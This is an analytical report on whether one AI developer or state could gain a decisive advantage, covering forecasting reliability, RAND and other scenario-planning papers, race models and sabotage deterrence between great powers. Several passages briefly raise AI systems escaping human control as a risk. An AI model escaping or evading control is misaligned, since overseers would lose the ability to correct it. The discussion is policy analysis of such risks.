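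Forecasters can build a record on easier questions, but slowly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 forecasts about AI from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on small probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When an unlikely event fails to happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and one of 3% scores 0.0009. When an ordinary event happens, forecasts of 60% and 70% score 0.16 and 0.09, so the gap between their scores is almost ninety times as large.

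*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought experts and superforecasters together between June and October 2022. To try to avoid the long wait for outcomes, the organisers also had participants predict one another's forecasts, and could score those predictions immediately. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst 20% put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

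This may mean that the people who best understand the other side's arguments worry less. But people often assume that others think as they do, which makes their predictions of others' views more accurate when their own view is common. A forecaster with an unusually high estimate could predict her colleagues' estimates poorly and still be right about the risk.

### The forecasters' record on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so their record is no reason to prefer either group's estimates of extreme risks.

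Both groups underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks, and LEAP's experts later did the same. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their forecasts for the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

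The miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved just one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

Forecasters in another survey did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that their median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding, so the two dates aren't directly comparable, but the LEAP experts expected slower progress.

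If experts underestimate the pace of AI progress, they probably also underestimate the chance of a sharp acceleration, but not necessarily the chance of a single winner. Suppose an analyst thinks a single winner requires a sharp acceleration and two further steps, and gives each of the three a 20% chance. Multiplied together, they give a 0.8% chance of a single winner. Raising the chance of acceleration to 50% raises the result to 2%, and even certainty would raise it only to 4%. The analyst would need separate evidence to change the other two numbers. Faster progress might make a lead more valuable, but several companies have produced the surprising gains, which counts against one of them staying far ahead.

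### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and Narayanan co-authored the LEAP paper. But they argue that a government has to justify the burdens it imposes on people, and that citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't justify them. They consider three ways a forecaster might defend the number.

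Forecasters can estimate a probability from past frequencies when they have records of many similar cases, as car insurers do with drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing is similar enough to extinction by AI, and that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. Unusual events can sometimes be forecast. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before it happened, though there had been many earlier wars to compare it with.

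The objection applies much more strongly to some steps toward a decisive lead than to others. Epoch has a record of how long AI developers stay ahead, which is relevant to whether one will keep its lead, though an intelligence explosion could make that record obsolete. No comparable record exists of AI developers turning a technical lead into power over governments, so the estimate for that step is much closer to the kind of guess Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

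A forecaster can also use a model. Astronomers, for example, can calculate how often large asteroid impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns include government decisions as well as technology. Sytsma's simulation supports their point, because its results depend heavily on a partly guessed range. Models still help analysts work out what a conclusion depends on, but that doesn't give a policymaker a probability.

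Forecasters are left with subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a number too close to zero to see on the chart. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate and payments for persuading others. The medians differ by a factor of about eight, and comparing the highest expert forecasts with the lowest superforecaster ones makes the disagreement look much larger.

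They argue that track records don't solve the problem either, because scoring can't detect someone who overestimates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

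Most of those trillion questions are needed to overcome luck on events unrelated to small risks. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, the number would fall to roughly 800. So it is possible in principle to detect that a forecaster overestimates rare risks, but nobody has 800 independent questions about AI disasters with known answers.

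Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. They add that an unsure forecaster should choose the upper end of her range, because some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. That advice is not quite right. If she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. This is about fifty times the lower figure but only half the upper one, and it is also the correct probability to use when calculating an expected loss.

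### Whether decisions imply a probability anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments can't avoid judging how likely an outcome is, because doing nothing is also a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. But people who agree that a risk is negligible may disagree about whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

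In the earlier example, a $10 billion programme was worthwhile for a government if the chance of foreign dominance was above 1%. A government that refuses to pay for it seems to be acting as though the chance is below 1%. But this inference holds only if officials accept the assumed loss and the fraction of it that the programme would remove. If they think the programme would remove less, they could refuse even if they put the chance above 1%. They might also refuse because the programme would be unfair or would make rivals hurry. A decision therefore implies at most a range of probabilities, and it isn't evidence that any of them is correct.

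The reply is strongest when the plausible estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Suppose a precaution against extinction from AI is worth taking only if the probability of extinction is above some threshold. The median expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament would both support the precaution if the threshold were 0.1%, and both would oppose it if the threshold were 5%. At 1%, they would disagree, and nobody could show which group was right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters most in cases like this, which also give a government the most reason to look for policies that don't depend on a probability estimate.

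A more accurate probability might also leave out what a government most needs to know. *The Probability Conflation (2023)*, part of a dispute with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who popularised superforecasting, questions whether more accurate forecasts of yes-or-no events help decision makers. It notes that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008. The Metaculus question about economic dominance has the same limitation, because a "yes" could mean either a very rich company that still pays its taxes and obeys the law or one that no government can control.

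## Strategy papers that plan for a breakthrough without giving it a probability

A government has to decide how much to spend on chips, security and foreign intelligence even if nobody can give it a reliable probability that one AI developer will dominate. Planners in this position often leave the probability unspecified and list several plausible futures, which they call worlds. They estimate how each policy would turn out in each world, then look for one that does tolerably well in most worlds and that they can change later. RAND, which helped develop this kind of planning during the Cold War, has published a series of papers since 2025 on preparing for an AI breakthrough that may never come.

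### Three policies in four worlds

Suppose a government is unsure whether there will be a sudden AI breakthrough and whether rivals could easily copy the leader's AI. That gives four possible scenarios. The government can carry on as before, or prepare by protecting its AI companies against theft, strengthening its infrastructure and watching foreign progress. It can also race to make the breakthrough first with a crash programme. The payoffs in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

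| Policy | No breakthrough, easy to copy | No breakthrough, hard to copy | Breakthrough, easy to copy | Breakthrough, hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20 | 15 | −20 | −60 |
| Prepare | 12 | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Race | −20 | 20 | −15 | 50 |

If the government gives the four worlds chances of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, it can multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. Carrying on has an expected value of 13.7, preparing 12.6 and racing −6.2, so the government should carry on.

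A planner who doesn't trust those percentages can compare regrets instead. The regret of a policy in a given world is

regret = best payoff any policy gets in that world − this policy's payoff

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret.

| Policy | No breakthrough, easy to copy | No breakthrough, hard to copy | Breakthrough, easy to copy | Breakthrough, hard to copy | Largest regret |
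|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 5 | 30 | 110 | 110 |
| Prepare | 8 | 6 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Race | 40 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 40 |

The government should prepare under this rule, because preparing means giving up a little if no breakthrough comes but avoids the disaster of having done nothing if one does.

The two rules give different answers only because the government assigned such a low probability to a breakthrough that is hard to copy. If the relative odds of the other three worlds stay the same, carrying on has the highest expected value when that probability is below about 3%, preparing does when it is between about 3% and 40%, and racing does when it is higher. An official who says 5% and another who says 30% can therefore agree to prepare without agreeing on the probability, which is the best reason for planning this way.

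The table also treats each policy as a single choice, although a government that prepares this year could still decide to race next year. That option is useful only if the warning comes early enough. If a crash programme takes two years to organise and the breakthrough is complete in six months, the option of starting one later has no value.

### What RAND assumes about a first mover

Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that it should take a first mover seriously because AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), is based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. It gives the example of a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't launch one in return. Even this would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, because a victim with nuclear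 weapons could still retaliate with them.

The wonder weapon is the only one of Mitre's five problems that clearly depends on one side being first. The second is that AGI might change the balance of power more gradually as armed forces adopt it, and Mitre points to historical evidence that adopting a technology matters more than being first to invent it. The other three are that amateurs could get expert help with building dangerous weapons, that an AI could escape human control, and that the race itself could lead to war.

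Matan Chorev, who now runs the same RAND division, is more doubtful about dominance. In a 2026 RAND interview, *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, he says that the United States and China will find it harder than they hoped to turn an advantage in AI into geopolitical dominance, because they will still depend on other countries for resources, components and markets. He expects smaller powers to fall further behind, since none has the chips, money, talent and energy to develop the best AI. On this view, the two countries could move further ahead of everyone else without either dominating the other.

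David Frelinger and Karl Mueller worry more about governments' beliefs about a first mover than about the first mover itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), they argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives countries into an all-out race, which is itself dangerous. A government that believes it is about to lose forever has a reason to attack while it still can, even if it is wrong. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that such fears make countries unpredictable and easy to misunderstand.

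### What RAND recommends either way

Mitre tests strategies against his five problems, and the popular ones do badly. A Manhattan Project for AGI would help the United States stay ahead but might spur China to race. A moratorium would reduce the danger of an uncontrollable AI, but another country might ignore it and take the lead. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he advises against designing a strategy around any one problem. At a minimum, he wants the government to understand what current AI can do so that a breakthrough doesn't surprise it.

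*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recommends being ready to change plans whether one is bullish or bearish about AI, although its title sounds like a prediction of disaster. Chorev and Predd recall that officials could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. Chorev evidently sees no conflict between planning for the worst and doubting that anyone will dominate. His position makes sense for plans, which cost little to write and are very useful in an emergency, but it is a much weaker argument for anything that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

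Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an opponent's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines, which made a surprise attack pointless because they would survive it. Being first is worth less if the follower has prepared well, so the payoff table is wrong to treat the first mover's prize as fixed. The hard case for this strategy is a wonder weapon so unlike anything before it that nobody has prepared the right defence.

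Jackson makes a related economic case for resilience. Suppose the leading country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to AI accidents, while a slower country gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. The slower country comes out $10 billion a year ahead. Jackson expects damaging accidents to become common as companies put AI agents into complicated systems, so he thinks a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still do better over the following decades.

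RAND's most ambitious attempt at such a plan is the "Freedom of Action" strategy of September 2026, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. It compares seven approaches. The United States could dominate AI and suppress rivals, develop superintelligence jointly with China, rely on informal coordination and good preparation, seek a verified global halt, or halt its own most advanced work and prevent foreign projects, by force if necessary. The other two approaches are a last resort in which people survive in scattered, self-sufficient settlements, and one that leaves safety to competition and rapid trial and error.

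The best approach depends on five uncertainties, including whether a single actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage. If one can, and the United States believes it could keep that advantage, going it alone may be sensible. If AI spreads too easily, nobody can use it to dictate terms to the world. The other uncertainties are how soon AI becomes too dangerous, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether one government can suppress another's AI programme.

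RAND recommends spending money now on things that several approaches need, rather than committing to one answer. These include AI safety research, tools for monitoring computing power and verifying agreements, reform of the security agencies, and emergency plans. Monitoring foreign data centres, for instance, would help a government whether it wanted to enforce a treaty or to dominate. Clark thinks American policy currently resembles the seventh approach, and compares it to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

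Some options conflict, though. If the United States visibly prepares to suppress Chinese AI projects, China will be less inclined to develop superintelligence jointly with the United States. A government may therefore be unable to keep every option open, and would have to decide which ones it most wants to keep.

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) call their starting measures "no-regret steps". The term is slightly too strong if regret has its technical meaning. In the example, preparing has some regret in three of the four worlds, and the government chooses it because the regret is never large.

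### Eight worlds for American strategy

Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government, consider more scenarios than RAND does. Their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), combines three uncertainties. AI may reach superintelligence, or it may stay "bounded and jagged", meaning it hits limits for a while and is much better at some tasks than at others. Rivals may find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy. China may be racing to build the most advanced AI, or focusing on using AI widely and imitating American advances.

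| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, and work with China on keeping AI under control |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, slow down for safety and share access with allies |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and strengthen the country against AI attacks |
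| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences or to block others |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily and get AI into wide use |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps by giving some away |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

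A first mover could gain a lasting advantage mainly in Worlds 1 and 2. Sullivan and Feldman don't usually assume a lead that nobody can ever close. They describe it as the extreme case of a world where copying is hard.

Very few policies are good in all eight worlds. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten chip export controls as far as anyone can enforce them. In World 7, the same controls would help less and might hurt American efforts to sell AI abroad. Secrecy is vital in World 1 but nearly useless in World 7. Computing power, electricity, basic research, skilled people and allies are useful in almost every world, though how much of each the country needs varies.

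Sullivan and Feldman do ask officials to judge which world is most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds had changed. For example, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed would count as a sign of superintelligence, and the time Chinese companies take to match American models would be evidence about copying.

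An official who follows this advice has to account for how the odds depend on each other. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 20% chance, hard copying 50% and a Chinese race 50%. If these are independent, World 1 and World 2 each have a 5% chance. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence, so World 2, in which the United States leads alone, would probably not last long. If superintelligence raises the chance of a Chinese race to 90%, World 1 rises to 9% and World 2 falls to 1%.

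None of the eight worlds is about one American company pulling ahead of the others, which Sullivan and Feldman treat as a choice for the US government. In World 1, the government would have to choose between merging the leading projects for better security and keeping several in competition for faster results. Sullivan and Feldman think a single national champion would add little security in World 3, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built.

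### Anthropic's two scenarios and OpenAI's open questions

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes only two futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States leaves these gaps open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains an advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

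The lead of 12 to 24 months is an outcome of the first scenario, not the current lead. Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead" in May 2026, which fits the seven-month average that Epoch AI found. Anthropic says it "may be possible to lock in" the longer lead if the United States acts soon, and it is asking the government to help.

Anthropic bases its case on computing power. It cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that with stronger controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments and so better algorithms, and that AI doing its own research will strengthen this effect. The lead would then widen by itself,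 as in the self-reinforcing runs of RAND's economic simulation. But Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line, and its first scenario has several American companies at the front, so it isn't predicting that one developer will dominate.

The two scenarios differ in both policy and outcome, which makes the policy look more effective than anyone has shown it to be. China might keep up despite tighter controls, or American companies might pull away without them because AI speeds up their research. Both of Anthropic's scenarios would be possible if the chance of a year-long lead were 30% with the controls and 25% without, and also if the chances were 90% and 5%. A government deciding how much to give up for the controls needs to know which pair is closer to the truth.

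Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, criticizes the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objects to its use of only two scenarios and to Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy new military AI in weeks. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls look worse, because China has time to build its own chip industry.

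Ding is less convincing when he mocks Anthropic for moving its date from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates. One of his readers also complained that he hardly considers the possibility that AI will soon improve itself. His historical cases are little help in predicting what would happen then, and Anthropic's scenarios have the same limitation if progress is slow.

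OpenAI's February paper, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), takes nearly the opposite approach. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom claimed to be able to predict the future or know the best course of action. The paper avoids forecasts and lists technical questions that AI developers could help answer, such as when AI will speed up military research and how much computing power a country will need. It connects some of these questions to the possibility of a decisive advantage but does not say whether one is likely.

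Pruet and colleagues give one example of what such an advantage might involve. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building twelve new missile submarines, and Pruet and colleagues calculate that before the last one first goes on patrol, detection technology would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service. Whoever reached that level first might be able to find the submarines that are supposed to survive a surprise attack. The example leaves out research on hiding submarines, which AI might also speed up.

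OpenAI's list is less useful than Anthropic's paper to an official who has to decide on chip exports this year. But she can learn from the list which facts might change her mind, which she can't learn from Anthropic's two scenarios.

### How the list of worlds affects the answer

An analysis without explicit probabilities still depends on a judgment about which worlds are likely enough to include. If the government in the example drops both breakthrough worlds from its table, the largest regret is 5 for carrying on, 8 for preparing and 40 for racing, so carrying on is the best choice under minimax regret. Dropping a world has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. A world that stays in the table has the same influence under minimax regret whether its probability is 20% or one in a million.

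Planners usually defend leaving out probabilities by saying they include only plausible scenarios, but deciding what is plausible is a rough judgement of probability. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* accepts AGI as a technically credible possibility because assuming the opposite could leave the country with no ideas if it arrives. That is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't enough for a government to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion on preparations.

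A list can also suggest unintended odds. Superintelligence arrives in four of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, so a reader could easily conclude that it has an even chance. If they had split bounded AI into a version that stalls next year and a version that stalls in 2035, superintelligence would arrive in only a third of the resulting twelve worlds.

Under minimax regret, adding a bad option can also change the choice among the others. Suppose an adviser proposes total mobilisation, with payoffs of −60, 0, −40 and 70 in the four worlds. Its largest regret is 80, so the government rejects it. But the proposal raises the best possible payoff in the last world from 50 to 70. The largest regret from preparing therefore rises to 50, while the largest regret from racing stays at 40, so the government now chooses to race. An adviser who wanted a race could get one by proposing something more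 extreme. Expected value doesn't have this problem, because adding an option leaves the scores of the others unchanged.

"Assume the worst" can also support opposite policies, depending on what the planner fears most. A planner who most fears a foreign breakthrough will look at the last column of the payoff table and race, for a payoff of 50. One who most fears losing control of a hastily built AI might replace that 50 with −100 and then prepare. Participants in a policy exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* debated, among other things, how American security might suffer if China reached AGI first. Their beliefs about the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a mathematical game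 and finds that adding shared dangers to the model, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its developers intend, could create conditions for cooperation.

One way to avoid this is to rule some policies out before comparing the rest. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies a government may consider, and that it should weigh the benefits to its own citizens only after applying that limit. This would stop a government from accepting a small chance of global catastrophe in exchange for a national advantage. But nearly every policy, including doing nothing, could conceivably lead to catastrophe, so the government would still have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before it rules a policy out.

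The people who write these scenarios may also have something to gain. Anthropic wants limits on its Chinese competitors, legal protection against companies that copy its models, and government help for American AI exports, and its preferred scenario includes all three. OpenAI's paper would make AI developers the main source of the information governments use to judge the dangers of AI. Clark, who praises RAND's call for more spending on safety, co-founded Anthropic. RAND's AGI centre lists among its funders Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Longview, which also fund other work on the dangers of AI, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

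Their arguments may still be right. Anthropic can point out that executives at leading Chinese AI companies also name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. A better test of a strategy paper is whether it includes scenarios in which its own advice fails. Sullivan served in the administration that imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China, but his essay describes a world in which such controls would be essentially useless because China has built good chips of its own. Anthropic's paper mentions the worry that controls might speed up China's chip industry but has no scenario in which that happens.

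## Acting on a small chance that a rival will dominate

A planner's table of possible worlds lists a fixed probability for each, but rivals change those probabilities by reacting to one another. A government that fears a foreign developer will dominate may hurry its own developers, sabotage the foreign project or offer a deal.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the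 teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and the gap between them is Δ. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

When e, which measures how much a team minds losing, is 1 and the gap between leader and follower is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. A gap of 0.6 lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Belief in a decisive lead raises e, because a team that expects to catch up later has less reason to mind losing. If e falls to 0.5 while the gap stays at 0.2, the chance of disaster is 60%.

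Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that more information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For example, suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and e is 1, meaning each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so it takes almost no precautions when the teams are nearly even. The lead averages a third, which makes the chance of disaster 67%.

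In the model, though, sharing information can lower the risk once each team knows its own capability. With e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 56% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

### The case for racing

The best-known argument for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects automated AI research to compress years of progress into a year or less, and the resulting superintelligence to do the same for military technology. A lead of months could then be decisive. He writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", so he wants the United States and its allies to develop it first. He also argues that a comfortable lead would give them time to slow down and work on safety at the most dangerous moment.

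*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing but shows why a government might choose it. In the paper's example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if it builds one. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would therefore build the AI. It would hold back only if something, such as an agreement, reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10%.

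In the race model, a leader ahead by at least e takes full precautions, which supports Aschenbrenner's point about safety. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that China would let the United States keep such a lead. If China expected to lose, it might attack the American project. If it thought it could still win, it might not attack, but then the race would be too close for the United States to slow down.

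### Sabotage as the answer to a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will try to stop a rival from finishing a superintelligent AI. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) If the rival lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate the other states. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

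A rival could begin by spying, then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run. It could then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that no bid for dominance is safe and that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the great powers. They want governments to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors check which ones are running ordinary services.

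The rule for deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile also applies to sabotage, except that the cost now includes retaliation. If p is the probability that the rival's project leads to permanent domination, H the loss from that, and f the chance that an attack prevents it, a state gains by attacking when

p × f × H > K + w × W

K is the direct loss from the attack, w is the chance that the attack starts a war, and W is the loss from that war. The table uses invented values, with H = 100 and W = 80.

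| Attack | Chance it works (f) | Direct cost (K) | Chance of war (w) | Better than doing nothing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 50% | 0.1 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 2 | 25% | 27.5% |

A government that raises its estimate of the chance that a rival will permanently dominate from 1.5% to 2% would switch from doing nothing to covert sabotage. Nobody can estimate that chance to within half a percentage point, and Metaculus's forecast of economic dominance by one company has varied by more than that. Because any one rival can attack, the most worried government determines whether an attack happens. If three governments put the chance at 0.5%, 1% and 3%, the third sabotages the project even though the other two would leave it alone.

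Even after p passes 27.5%, covert sabotage remains a better option than a missile strike until p reaches about 70%. But if the project's owner improves its security until covert sabotage works only 5% of the time, missiles become the best option at about 28%. The same improvement raises the threshold for covert sabotage from 1.8% to 18%. Better security therefore prevents many small attacks but makes a large one more likely if a rival is badly frightened. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also worry that deterrence would depend on missiles alone if AI projects became very hard to hack.

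### RAND's objections and the replies

Within weeks, RAND published a critical response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). It argues that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because the state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, and so might as well try. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that the threat would still help by making the state spend money on protection instead of research and by steering it away from the riskiest methods. Hendrycks and Khoja could add that a state that stops early keeps the money it would have spent on the project. But these losses are small compared with what a state would gain by dominating the world, so the objection still has force when a government thinks it has a real chance of finishing.

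Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to easier targets, such as badly protected company networks and fragile chip supply chains. Mazarr's argument is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but delaying one training run would take a much smaller attack. The attacker would then have to attack again or use the delay to reach an agreement.

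It is also hard to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is bidding for dominance, and that spies would notice 80% of real bids but also raise the alarm in 10% of cases without one. About 70% of alarms would then be false. Mazarr fears that two countries watching each other this closely could create a hair-trigger "balance of AI terror".

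Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections and clear warnings would help. Both points are true, but a policy of attacking in response to a warning makes each false alarm more harmful. They also propose a red line against having a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human involvement. Critics reply that this process might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years. Recognising that a developer has crossed the line could also take a long time. METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence of acceleration even after working inside Anthropic with its cooperation.

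Critics at RAND also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence, because they see the state trying to dominate everyone else as the aggressor. But a government can't tell from outside whether a rival wants to dominate it or only to avoid being dominated, because the rival could build the same data centres for either reason.

Mazarr's deeper disagreement is about the speed of change. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, in some fields long before others, so no single moment will give anyone an overwhelming advantage. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep roughly level and make their infrastructure harder to disrupt. He points out that the Cold War was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas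 MAIM relies on each side being able to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption, but think it needs to last only until countries can verify an agreement.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want data centres to stay vulnerable, to discourage bids for dominance, while Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and strengthen them to discourage attacks. Mazarr's advice is better if progress is gradual, because an attack would achieve little and the main danger is panic. But if one country could leap ahead in a few months, well-protected data centres would help it do so.

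### How large a usable lead must be

The arguments for racing and for sabotage both depend on the assumption that the first superintelligence would bring dominance. Katzke and Futerman list two conditions for this. Military capability has to jump very quickly, because otherwise rivals would build their own systems or intervene in time. The AI also has to overcome nuclear deterrence. They grant both conditions for the sake of argument, then point out that an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. Progress fast enough to bring dominance would also leave very little time to make the AI safe.

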